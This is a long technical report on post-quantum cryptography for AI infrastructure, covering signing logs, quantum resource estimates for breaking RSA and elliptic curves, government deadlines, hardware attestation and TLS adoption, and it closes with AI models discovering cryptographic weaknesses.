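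The witnesses' keys also need replacing, because a forger who could imitate the witnesses could make a false checkpoint look approved. Rekor's second version starts a new log each year and freezes the old one, so each frozen log needs its own post-quantum checkpoint. Nvidia's *Rekor v2 Signing* adds that entries in this version carry no signed time. A separate authority has to supply one, and the key it signs with needs replacing too.

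### Post-quantum proposals

Much of the software for a post-quantum log already exists. Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum*, by a Google team, reports that some logs and the team's test witnesses already sign checkpoints with ML-DSA. Sigstore's public service has been slower. Sigstore (2025) planned to wait for a vetted implementation in the standard library of Go, the programming language it relies on. Go 1.27 adds ML-DSA, according to *A Post-Quantum Future for Let's Encrypt*. Sigstore has since decided to keep the first version of Rekor as its default, partly because the post-quantum change will force users to update their software anyway.

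*Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) compares three designs. The figures are for ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA. The two certificate designs also include the protection for the log.

| Design | What gains post-quantum protection | Signature file | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore today | Nothing | 6.5 KB | 1.7 KB |
| Second signature on the log | Log | 16.9 KB | 6.4 KB |
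| Second signature in each certificate | Log and certificates | 43.6 KB | 19.3 KB |
| One signature for a batch of certificates | Log and certificates | 15.1 KB | 0.5 KB |

Even 43.6 kilobytes is tiny compared with a model, but the log also has to store entries for a vast number of small software packages. Batching saves space by putting up to 295 certificates in a hash tree and signing only the root. However, developers have to wait for a batch to fill, and existing software cannot read the new certificates. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* proposes a more thorough redesign that would reduce the data needed for a check to little more than a signed checkpoint.

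All three of Conner's designs keep the older form of signature on the model itself. A secure log reduces the risk, because a forger who recovers a model's temporary key in 2034 cannot add a log entry dated to the few minutes in 2026 when the key's certificate was valid. Protecting the log first makes sense because it requires the fewest changes and limits the damage from every other broken key.

Campbell (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Security*, proposes MBOM-PQC, a scheme specifically for AI. It combines a detailed bill of materials for models with ML-DSA or hybrid signatures and a five-level scale for rating organisations. Campbell derived it from 54 policy documents, papers and incident reports, and has not tested it on a working system. Campbell also warns of "harvest-now, forge-later" attacks, in which someone collects signed models today to forge signatures later. This warning overstates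 the value of collecting signed models, because a future forger needs only the public key, which is usually still available.

The scheme would put data, training and signatures in one record, which is its main strength. The main obstacle is that someone has to fill the record in, which would be harder than signing it with ML-DSA. More than nine in ten models on Hugging Face do not even name their datasets.

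ML-DSA could fail too. *PQC Evidence Records* (Alhemeiri, 2026) builds on an older internet standard under which archives renew each record with a new algorithm before the old one breaks. As a precaution, a log could add an SLH-DSA signature to the last checkpoint of each frozen year. This would add only about 8 kilobytes a year and keep the old entries trustworthy even if someone broke both elliptic curves and lattices.

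## 2019 to 2026: falling cost estimates and earlier deadlines

How soon anyone needs to replace a P-256 key depends on when a quantum computer will be able to break it. Researchers can't predict when that will happen, but they can estimate how large the computer must be and compare that with existing machines. Their size estimates have fallen steeply since 2019, and several official deadlines have moved earlier.

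### Physical and logical qubits

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. A quantum computer stores its data in physical qubits, which are circuits, atoms or ions, and these are unreliable. Most of the estimates below assume that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong. At that rate, a long calculation such as Shor's algorithm, which needs many millions of operations, would fail almost at once.

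Error correction spreads the state of one logical qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly compares neighbouring physical qubits without reading the stored value, and an ordinary computer uses the results to work out which ones have errors. In the surface code, the best-understood method, the qubits sit on a flat grid and one logical qubit often takes hundreds of them. Adding physical qubits helps only if their error rate is below a certain threshold. Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, announced in December 2024, achieved an error rate below that threshold, as Mothukuri and Parizi report.

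According to *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026), breaking RSA-2048 takes about 1,330 logical qubits and a billion Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. These gates take the most resources because each one uses up specially prepared qubits called magic states. With 1,330 qubits and a billion steps, there are about 1.3 trillion opportunities for an error, so the error rate per qubit per step must be below one in 10 trillion. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve key takes a similar number of logical qubits but only about 100 million Toffoli gates.

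### From 20 million qubits to under a million

Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million physical qubits. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each connected only to its nearest neighbours, with an error rate of 0.1% and a round of error correction every microsecond. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, kept those assumptions and lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week.

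Much of the saving came from a method of arithmetic that Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher had found in 2024. The older design stored whole 617-digit numbers in the quantum computer, while the newer one works with their remainders after division by small primes. For example, 47 and 53 leave remainders of 5 and 4 after division by 7. Multiplying these gives 20, which leaves 6, the same remainder as 47 × 53. Remainders for enough different primes determine the full answer.

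Gidney's example uses about 25,000 primes of 22 bits each. The machine processes one prime at a time and adds each result to a running total, keeping only the total's leading digits. The total is slightly wrong, but Shor's algorithm can still find the period from it.

The 2024 method needed only about a sixth as many logical qubits as the 2019 design, but 2 trillion Toffoli gates instead of 3 billion. Gidney cut that gate count more than a hundredfold. He also packed idle logical qubits more densely and used a newer technique to prepare magic states in less space.

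The new design needs a smaller machine but runs it for longer. At its upper limits of a million qubits and a week, it uses 168 million qubit-hours, compared with 160 million for the 2019 design. An attacker would still much prefer the new design, because building the qubits is the hard part and someone who has kept a recording for years can wait another week.

### Elliptic curves and the designs of 2026

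Elliptic curves matter more than RSA for most of the connections and attestations in an AI system. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026) estimates that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve. The team, mostly from Google, studied secp256k1, Bitcoin's curve, which is the same size as P-256. An earlier estimate for a different kind of hardware was about 9 million physical qubits.

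One version of the attack uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. The control system needs about 10 microseconds to react to each gate, and the team allows another 50% for overheads, so the attack takes about 23 minutes. A version with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates takes 18 minutes.

The reduction comes from a smaller circuit for adding points on the curve, along with the same dense storage that Gidney used. The team kept the circuit secret to avoid helping attackers and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a statement without learning the secret behind it. The proof shows that the team has a circuit of the stated size that gave correct answers on 9,000 test inputs. The inputs were derived from the circuit, so the team could not pick easy ones.

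The proof does not cover the conversion to physical qubits, which depends on assumptions about hardware. But outsiders no longer have to take the circuit on trust. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) notes that an independent, openly published design with comparable resource requirements followed in June.

Other researchers reached lower numbers by assuming different hardware. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, propose a machine that holds atoms in beams of light and moves them around. Because the machine can bring any two atoms together, it can use error-correcting codes that fit far more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones. However, each round of error correction takes a millisecond instead of a microsecond. A machine with the 10,000 qubits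 in the title would need more than two years to break one elliptic-curve key. Doing so in ten days would take about 26,000 qubits.

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) relies on superconducting qubits designed to resist bit flips, which are errors that swap 0 and 1. Because cat qubits rarely suffer bit flips, the machine can devote nearly all its error correction to phase flips, the other kind of quantum error, which change the sign of an amplitude. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, a company that builds these qubits. Their RSA estimate of 22,593 qubits requires a cat qubit to last about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If it lasted only an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

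| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Assumed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 0.1% |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | Just under 0.1% |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | 0.05% for phase flips, almost no bit flips |
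| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | 0.1% |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | 10 days | Just under 0.1% |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | About 30,000 | 1 hour | 0.05% for phase flips, almost no bit flips |

A design that needs fewer qubits isn't necessarily easier to build. Another 2026 design, called Pinnacle, would break RSA-2048 in a month with 98,000 superconducting qubits. Babbush and colleagues object that it connects each qubit to ten others and uses codes that still lack efficient decoding software. They think half a million qubits with simpler connections would probably be more feasible.

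The newest result, dated 25 November, reduces how long a machine must run without an error. Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, split the attack on Bitcoin's curve into 102 separate runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. Their baseline is a single run with 1,457 qubits and 39.3 million gates. Because the machine can start afresh after each run, it could tolerate logical errors nearly four times as often, though the attack takes almost nine times as much work in total. Part of the gain comes from symmetries that P-256 lacks, but a simpler way of splitting the attack still makes the largest run 2.8 times smaller. Guang and colleagues do not estimate physical qubits.

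For recorded traffic, a quantum computer's speed matters as much as its size. A machine that breaks a key in 20 minutes would open a thousand recorded chats, each with its own key, in about two weeks, while one that takes ten days per key would need 27 years. The slower machine would still threaten signatures, because an attacker who broke the key of a 47-day web certificate in ten days would have more than a month left to forge signatures with it.

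### The machines of late 2026

No machine is close to these requirements. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reported a Google experiment on up to 105 qubits, and a half-million-qubit machine would be nearly 5,000 times larger. The gap looks narrower for atom-based machines. Cain and colleagues cite fault-tolerant operations on up to 500 atoms and an array that held 6,100, although nobody had yet computed with that array. Their ten-day design needs about four times as many atoms as the array held.

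Counts of logical qubits are harder to compare. Quantum.world also describes calculations by Quantinuum and JPMorganChase, the largest of which used 2,132 physical two-qubit gates and 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones. The researchers did not claim that the whole computation was fault-tolerant. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that its code detects errors without correcting them. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports a calculation with 70 error-corrected logical qubits. All these counts are well short of 1,200, and the calculations were far shorter than an attack on a key.

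Quantum computers are also far from reliable enough to break RSA-2048. Hughes (2026) reports in *'A new record in quantum error correction'* that Quantinuum's Helios processor reached a failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. Even if that rate applied to every logical operation, it would be 50 million times too high. However, below the error-correction threshold, errors fall exponentially as engineers put more physical qubits into each logical one, so the gap is easier to close than its size suggests.

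### Forecasts and doubts

Mothukuri and Parizi report that the estimated chance of a code-breaking machine by 2034 doubled from 17% in the Global Risk Institute's 2022 survey to 34% in its 2024 survey. The 47 experts in the later survey answered before Gidney's 2025 paper and later developments, so they might well give a higher figure today.

Companies plan to build machines with 100,000 or more physical qubits by the early 2030s. Mothukuri and Parizi calculate that 100,000 physical qubits would provide only 100 to 400 logical qubits, which is too few, but they assume older error-correcting codes that need 250 to 1,000 physical qubits for each logical one. The machine Cain and colleagues describe would need only about 20, so 100,000 physical qubits would be more than enough if the design works as they expect.

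Sceptics can point to a poor record of prediction. Mothukuri and Parizi acknowledge repeated delays over the past two decades and expect that wiring, refrigeration or control electronics could cause more. The published estimates also assume better hardware than anyone can make. Ivezic (2026) objects in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's figure assumes a perfect grid, whereas real chips have defective qubits that require extra resources to work around.

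According to *Is RSA broken?*, an anonymous monitoring site, the largest number that Shor's algorithm has factored on real hardware is 21. Ordinary computers factored an 896-bit number in September 2026. This gap is a poor guide to when quantum computers will be able to break RSA. Shor's algorithm cannot run at useful sizes without large-scale error correction, so its record could stay tiny for years and then rise quickly.

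Pappalardo and colleagues suggest a better milestone: solving a 512-bit Diffie–Hellman problem of the kind that left servers open to Logjam. They estimate this would take 208 logical qubits, or 6,656 cat qubits running for 21 minutes, and it would exercise every part of the attack on RSA-2048. However, a machine that passed this test might be only a few years from breaking real keys, which is less time than many organisations need to migrate.

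Babbush and colleagues concede that the estimates cannot keep falling at this rate. They also think the attack on elliptic curves may have more room for improvement than the attack on RSA, because researchers have studied it less. Google's decision to withhold its circuit sets a precedent. Google still published the totals, but a government with a better attack would probably publish nothing.

The sceptics have a good case against naming a year with confidence, but a weaker one against migrating now. Even if a planner halves the experts' probability estimate, there is still a one-in-six chance of a code-breaking quantum computer by 2034.

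### Deadlines and whom they bind

The main American deadlines are below, along with Google's target for its own systems.

| Date | Who must act | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Buyers and sellers of new US national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms |
| 2029 | Google, by its own choice | Completed migration |
| End of 2030 | US federal agencies | Post-quantum key exchange in their most important systems |
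| End of 2030, if the rule is adopted | Some federal contractors | NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones |
| End of 2031 | US federal agencies | Post-quantum signatures in the same systems |
| 2035 | Users bound by NIST's standards, under a draft timetable | No more use of RSA-2048 |

*Is RSA broken?* reports that NIST's draft timetable would discourage RSA-2048 from 2030 and forbid it from 2035. President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on 22 June 2026. Otto says the order moves the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, which is roughly right for key exchange but too broad. The order's text (Federal Register, 2026) covers only high-value assets and systems where a breach would have a severe effect. It excludes national security systems, gives agencies an extra year for signatures and sets no date for their less important systems.

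Kelley (2026) reports in *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* that, within three days of the order, the White House budget office told agencies to migrate in phases and submit their plans. The order depends on available funds, and nobody can sue the government for missing its deadlines.

National security systems, which include military and intelligence networks, instead follow the NSA's list of approved algorithms, currently the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). Otto reports that new purchases must comply from 1 January 2027, less than four weeks away. That deadline does not by itself require anyone to replace older equipment.

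Google's target applies only to Google, although its customers would benefit. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) notes that the company brought it forward from 2030. In Britain, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up their migration and recommended a measured approach for most others, but there is no penalty for ignoring this advice.

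None of these American rules is specific to AI, and the executive order does not mention it. They apply to AI developers mainly through government contracts. A company that sells a new system for national security use has to meet CNSA 2.0 from January. None of the rules sets a deadline for companies that sell only to the public.

The contractor rule could reach much further. Officials have until 19 December 2026 to propose it and must still decide which contractors it covers. As worded, the order would require those companies to meet NIST's signature standards as well as its key-exchange standard by the end of 2030, a year before the agencies they supply. An AI developer that serves government and private customers from the same data centres would probably find it easier to upgrade everything than to run two versions.

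## 2023 to 2026: post-quantum keys in chips, enclaves and AI services

Most people who open a chatbot in a browser already use ML-KEM for key exchange. Post-quantum signatures are much less widely used. The signatures that authenticate a server's firmware, enclave and website still mostly rely on RSA or elliptic curves, and replacing them sometimes requires buying new hardware.

The table below shows the situation in December 2026, starting with the deepest hardware layer. A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a small security chip that stores keys and records how a machine started up. LMS is a hash-based signature scheme, and Caliptra is an open design for a chip's root of trust. P-384 is an elliptic curve like P-256 but with longer keys, and Shor's algorithm breaks both.

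| Link | In use now | Announced replacement | Can installed hardware change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's root of trust | Key and boot code fixed at the factory | Caliptra 2.1, with ML-DSA | No |
| Firmware signing | RSA or elliptic curves on older chips; post-quantum checks on some Intel chips since 2023; LMS on AMD's EPYC 9006 | Intel: all new platforms by 2030 | Only if the boot code already supports the new method |
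| Intel SGX and TDX attestation | P-256 | No separate date; all new platforms by 2030 | Probably, through new signing software |
| AMD SEV-SNP attestation | P-384, under RSA-4096 certificates | None in AMD's list of features | Possibly, with new firmware and certificates |
| Nvidia GPU attestation | P-384 | No date; Nvidia is a Caliptra partner | Unclear |
| TPMs | RSA-2048 and P-256 on most older chips | ML-KEM and ML-DSA in version 1.85 of the standard | Rarely |
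| Key-management modules | RSA and elliptic curves; also ML-KEM and ML-DSA on some products | Already on sale | Often, through a firmware update |
| Key exchange with AI services | X25519MLKEM768 in current browsers | In service | Yes |
| Certificates of AI services | RSA and elliptic curves | Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue new ones by the end of March 2027 | Yes, once browsers accept them |

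### Keys that nobody can replace

When a server starts, its processor runs a small program from read-only memory. This program checks the signature on the first piece of firmware against a public key, or the hash of one, that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The firmware then checks the next program, and so on up to the operating system. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026) call this secure boot in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*. Unlike measured boot, secure boot halts the machine at the first bad signature.

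Manufacturers make the first step permanent because an attacker who took over the software could otherwise replace the burned-in key. But this means the algorithm can't be changed either, so a chip that left the factory with only an RSA check will accept RSA signatures for as long as it runs.

An attacker who can forge the old RSA signature can bypass stronger checks later in the boot process. If a manufacturer releases firmware that starts only an operating system with a valid ML-DSA signature, the attacker can write different firmware without that rule and forge its RSA signature, and the read-only program will start it.

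Intel (2026) says it first added quantum-resistant protection for microcode, the code that controls how a processor carries out instructions, to PCs in 2023 and to servers in 2024. The company describes its work on firmware signing as "nearing completion" and promises post-quantum algorithms throughout all new platforms by 2030. The promise does not cover older machines, and a server bought in 2029 could easily still be running in 2035.

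### Firmware signatures made from hashes

Hash-based signatures suit firmware well because the chip has to store only a public key of 32 to 64 bytes, and checking a signature requires only hashing. D'Onghia and Lioy cite a comparison in which hash-based schemes performed best at verification. They also prefer these schemes because a key in silicon has to last for many years, and cryptographers understand hash functions better than lattices.

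LMS and a similar scheme, XMSS, have signatures of about 2.5 to 12 kilobytes, according to D'Onghia and Lioy. These are generally smaller than SLH-DSA signatures, but the signer must record which one-time keys it has used. For firmware, the manufacturer keeps that record on a guarded machine, and the chips in customers' servers never sign. The manufacturer also signs rarely, and at one release a month, a tree of 1,024 one-time keys would last 85 years.

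The same schemes would be a poor choice for attestation, because a chip may have to sign attestations many times a day and could lose its record of used keys in a power failure. AMD lists post-quantum support for its EPYC 9006 server processors as "LMS only" and lists none for earlier generations. The feature therefore presumably covers firmware checks, and an EPYC 9006 enclave would still sign its attestations with an elliptic-curve key.

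AMD's list also includes protection against unspecified physical and side-channel attacks on the EPYC 9006, so customers cannot yet assume that this protection would stop an interposer like the one in DDRop.

Other makers have chosen SLH-DSA. lowRISC, the organisation behind the open-source security chip OpenTitan, reports that its first production chips can already check SLH-DSA signatures at startup. It has also designed extensions to the chip's cryptographic coprocessor to support ML-DSA and ML-KEM.

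### Caliptra

Caliptra, whose partners include Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and AMD, is an attempt to give many kinds of data centre chip the same root of trust. The CHIPS Alliance specification, *Caliptra*, describes a block of circuitry and firmware that chipmakers build into processors, GPUs, network cards or disks. The block verifies its own firmware, records hashes of the code and settings that the rest of the chip starts with, and signs those records with keys unique to the chip.

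Caliptra combines a secret in the chip with a hash of the first layer of firmware to derive a key, then combines that key with a hash of the next layer to derive another. Changing the firmware therefore changes the keys that depend on it. The specification also allows renewable identities, so a company that buys a used server can enrol it under a new identity and revoke that identity later. The server's owner can also require its own signature on firmware, alongside the manufacturer's.

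Caliptra 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced in October 2025, includes hardware for both ML-DSA and ML-KEM, with defences against attackers who measure a chip's power use or timing. According to ABI Research, it uses ML-DSA-87 and ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version of each. Slides by CHIPS Alliance (2025) show that Caliptra 2.0 already supported older and post-quantum algorithms side by side, which helps during a migration when some verifiers support only the older ones.

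A design released in late 2025 takes years to reach working servers, and nobody can add it to existing chips. The Caliptra name also doesn't guarantee a particular algorithm. AMD lists Caliptra as integrated in the EPYC 9006 but lists LMS as the chip's only post-quantum method, so a buyer should ask which version of Caliptra a chip contains and which of its algorithms the manufacturer has enabled.

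Because the design is open, outsiders can inspect it, and the CHIPS Alliance wants chipmakers to use the code unmodified so that they do not introduce their own mistakes. But one serious flaw in the shared read-only code could affect chips from several companies. Such a flaw could also weaken protections like Apple's, which require roots of trust from independent suppliers, if both suppliers used Caliptra.

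### Attestation keys in processors and GPUs

Attestation keys are in principle easier to replace than boot keys, because a chip can generate new ones. *SoK* (2025), a study of enclaves in public clouds, traces the signatures in an Intel TDX attestation. The processor produces a report and protects it with a symmetric authentication code, which quantum computers do not threaten. A special enclave checks the code and signs the report with an attestation key. A machine-specific key signs the attestation key, and Intel signs the certificate for the machine's key.

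Intel supplies the signing enclave as software, so it could presumably release one that uses ML-DSA. It has changed the signature method before. Intel documents attestation formats for ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature, and for an older scheme called EPID. But *Services to Meet Today's Heightened Security Demands*, from Intel, describes only ECDSA for verifying SGX and TDX attestations, and Intel's post-quantum roadmap does not mention attestation separately.

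*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a similar path from a signed measurement to AMD's certificates. New firmware could perhaps derive an ML-DSA key from the secret already built into each chip. AMD would then have to issue a certificate for every upgraded chip.

Even a successful upgrade would leave a weakness on chips that still check firmware with old RSA or elliptic-curve boot keys. An attacker who forged a firmware signature could load firmware that signed false attestations with the new ML-DSA key.

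Outsiders have a harder time judging what Nvidia could change. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how the system works from scattered and incomplete information, and only the driver module on the host had open source code. A service that checks a processor and a GPU together may rely on further signatures. Intel runs one that sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, verifies the signed token Nvidia returns, and copies that token's contents into its own. Both companies run these services online, so they can change those signatures without touching customers' machines.

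### TPMs and device attestation standards

Data centres use TPMs to identify servers before giving them access to anything valuable, such as the key to a weight file. Matthew Garrett, a security and firmware developer, observes in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. He wrote this two days after the NSA's December advisory raised doubts about P-256. These TPMs can use RSA-2048 instead, but they sign much more slowly with it, which is a problem if every connection needs a signature from the chip.

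Garrett also gives a reason not to abandon these chips quickly. Extracting a private key from a TPM probably costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in a TPM is still safer than a strong key on a disk, which malware can copy for almost nothing. Garrett says he has no idea how much breaking P-256 costs.

The attacks differ in the access they require as well as in price. A thief needs the chip itself to extract a key, whereas someone who can break P-256 needs only the public key and could attack thousands of servers remotely. An operator could reduce both risks by requiring two signatures, one from the TPM's P-256 key and one from an ML-DSA key in software. An impostor would then need to break P-256 and also steal the file containing the ML-DSA key.

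The Trusted Computing Group, which maintains the TPM standard, added ML-KEM and ML-DSA in version 1.85. Older chips generally lack the memory or circuits to run these algorithms, so most owners will have to wait for new TPMs.

GPUs, network cards and disks usually identify themselves through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard for attestation between the parts of a server. In Nvidia's confidential mode, the GPU and the processor's enclave also use SPDM to agree on the keys that encrypt the data between them. SPDM 1.4, from 2025, added the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Intel's *Securing the Future* confirms that the company is integrating post-quantum methods into SPDM. New hardware does not always use the latest version, however. Nvidia's BlueField-4, a processor that handles networking and security in AI data centres, attests through SPDM 1.1, according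 to Converge Digest.

Signatures matter more than key exchange on the link between a processor and a GPU. An attacker would have to tap wires inside the server to harvest that traffic, but a forged device certificate could let a fake component pass as genuine.

Key-management modules are further along. These are tamper-resistant machines that hold an organisation's most important keys, including those that wrap the data keys for model weights. Thales' *Caliptra Compliance and Cryptographic Security* advertises ML-DSA and ML-KEM support on the company's modules. An operator with such a module can re-wrap its data keys now, without waiting for new processors.

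### How much longer an attestation becomes

The TDX attestation above has four certificates, counting Intel's intermediate and root certificates. Each contains a public key and a signature, and the attestation has its own signature. The table gives the total in bytes for P-256, ML-DSA-65 and the smaller version of FN-DSA, the compact lattice scheme that NIST has yet to standardise.

| Part | P-256 | ML-DSA-65 | FN-DSA-512 |
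|---|---|---|---|
| Four public keys | 256 | 7,808 | 3,588 |
| Four certificate signatures | 256 | 13,236 | 2,664 |
| Signature on the attestation | 64 | 3,309 | 666 |
| Total | 576 | 24,353 | 6,918 |

ML-DSA-65 therefore makes the keys and signatures about 42 times as long. The whole file would grow by a smaller factor, because certificates also contain names, dates and other details that don't grow. AMD's chain would grow only about sevenfold, since it already contains long RSA keys and signatures. Most verifiers keep their own copy of the root certificate, so leaving it out of the file can save 5,261 bytes.

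The 24,353-byte chain would take about 20 milliseconds to reach a phone over a 10-megabit connection, too short a time to notice. Some devices inside a server send attestations over a slow management bus. At 100 kilobits a second, the same chain would take about two seconds instead of a twentieth of a second, and a server with eight GPUs might have to send eight such chains.

Storage also limits small chips. An IETF draft for devices with little memory recommends saving a private key as the short seed that generates it. For ML-DSA-65, the seed takes 32 bytes instead of the full key's 4,032. The device still needs permanent storage for its certificates, because they contain someone else's signature, which it cannot regenerate from a seed.

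There is little experimental evidence on the speed of post-quantum attestation. D'Onghia and Lioy cite one test that compared ECDSA with early versions of ML-DSA and FN-DSA for remote attestation. Falcon, the early version of FN-DSA, was the most efficient at signing and verifying, but D'Onghia and Lioy don't report the times. In *QCIVET*, Yeniaras and Karimov (2026) mention another project that added ML-DSA to a TPM-based attestation process. These projects suggest that post-quantum attestation works, but neither account shows how long it would take on a busy AI server.

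Falcon's result is encouraging, but many security chips lack the floating-point hardware Falcon needs. D'Onghia and Lioy recommend designing attestation so that the signature algorithm can change, which would let a manufacturer start with ML-DSA and switch algorithms later.

### Delays in TLS connections

Post-quantum key exchange adds very little time to ordinary connections. Cloudflare reports that TLS 1.3 with hybrid ML-KEM is faster than the older TLS 1.2 without it. The comparison makes ML-KEM look faster than it is, because TLS 1.3 saves a round trip between browser and server with any key exchange. But it does show that a service can upgrade from TLS 1.2 to TLS 1.3 with ML-KEM without becoming slower.

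Cloudflare expects larger signatures to slow some short connections. A server can normally send about 14,600 bytes before it has to wait for an acknowledgement. By a rough calculation, a handshake using ML-DSA-65 slightly exceeds that limit, with 13,831 bytes of keys and signatures and 1,120 bytes for the server's half of the hybrid key exchange, or 14,951 bytes in total. The connection therefore needs another round trip, which takes about 70 milliseconds between London and New York.

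A chatbot user who waits several seconds for an answer would not notice the delay. An AI agent that opens 100 new connections to different tools, one after another, would lose seven seconds, but it could avoid most of that by reusing open connections.

Merkle Tree Certificates, which the IETF is developing, would avoid sending most of the signatures. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) explains that the certificate authority adds each website's name and public key to a log. The authority and another organisation then sign a checkpoint covering the whole log. Browsers fetch the signed checkpoint separately and reuse it. The website sends only its public key, a signature on the handshake and a short proof that its record is in the log.

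For a log of a million records, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. With ML-DSA-65, the website would send about 5,900 bytes of keys, signatures and proof, well within the limit, instead of 13,831. A browser without a recent checkpoint would still need the longer form.

Cloudflare has completed a pilot with Chrome and plans to issue its first such certificates early in 2027, free of charge. Chrome must still approve Cloudflare as an issuer before trusting them. Cloudflare (2026) has also brought forward its target for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027. The target covers its own products and infrastructure. Cloudflare will require critical vendors to protect its data in the same way, but customers can follow their own timetable for their servers.

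### How far adoption has got

The share of human web traffic to Cloudflare that uses post-quantum key exchange has risen quickly. InfoQ (2025) reported 29% at the start of 2025, and Cloudflare (2026) reported over 65% in April 2026. GeekRadar reports 73% by early December. Current versions of Chrome, Edge and Firefox support the hybrid exchange, and Cloudflare has enabled it for every site on its network.

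The 73% covers only key exchange. Those connections still use older certificates, so someone who could forge one in real time could impersonate the website despite ML-KEM. The figure is also probably higher than the share for the web as a whole, because it comes from a single company's network, where every site supports the new exchange.

Adoption is lower when software makes the request, which is how many companies send prompts to AI models. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data, reports that 57.3% of all requests had post-quantum protection, up from 32.0% a year earlier, and that 35.5% of requests were automated. If about 70% of human requests had this protection that quarter, roughly a third of automated ones did. This is only an estimate, and automated traffic includes web crawlers as well as programs that call AI models, but it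 suggests that a company should check its own software rather than rely on the figure for browsers.

Cloudflare also sits between the user and the AI company's server. It decrypts the prompt on its own network and forwards it over a separate connection, which may use an older key exchange. An attacker could then record the encrypted prompt on that second connection and decrypt it later with a quantum computer, even though the user's browser showed a post-quantum connection.

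Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* tracks this second link by scanning Cloudflare customers' servers daily and counting how many support X25519MLKEM768. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) warns against comparing this count directly with the chart for browsers. Every server counts equally, regardless of how many prompts it handles, so multiplying the two percentages would not give the share of prompts protected all the way.

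Long-lived keys have barely changed. GitGuardian is a company that searches for passwords and keys that developers have exposed. Ferry (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography After Anthropic and the NSA*, reports that under 1% of the private keys GitGuardian observed in November 2026 were post-quantum. Of the rest, 55% were RSA and 45% elliptic-curve keys.

This is consistent with the 73%, because browsers' temporary ML-KEM keys never appear in a file for GitGuardian to find. It mostly finds keys that people store, such as those for signing software or logging in to servers. The sample doesn't show how much traffic or how many systems depend on these keys, and it over-represents careless owners and older keys, which have had more time to leak. But even if it understated adoption fivefold, the true figure would be under 5%.

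GitGuardian's sample also excludes keys that never leave a TPM, a processor or a key-management module. These keys sign attestations and protect model weights, and for most of them the only public evidence of progress is what manufacturers choose to publish.

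## November and December 2026: weaknesses found with AI models

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the type of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Two days later, the US government disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said the two are unrelated, but much of the early coverage connected them. Otto, for instance, presented the government's warning as a response to the lattice papers.

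The lattice attack targets the replacement algorithms and requires far more computation than anyone can carry out. The undisclosed findings concern older algorithms, and the few people who know how much computation those attacks require have not said.

### Two attacks in July

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two new attacks that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found.

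One attack was on HAWK, the only lattice scheme among the nine signature candidates that NIST was still considering. The model found a previously unknown symmetry in HAWK's lattice. CyberScoop reports that this halves the effective strength of a key, so HAWK would need keys twice as long, which would remove much of its appeal. HAWK's team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

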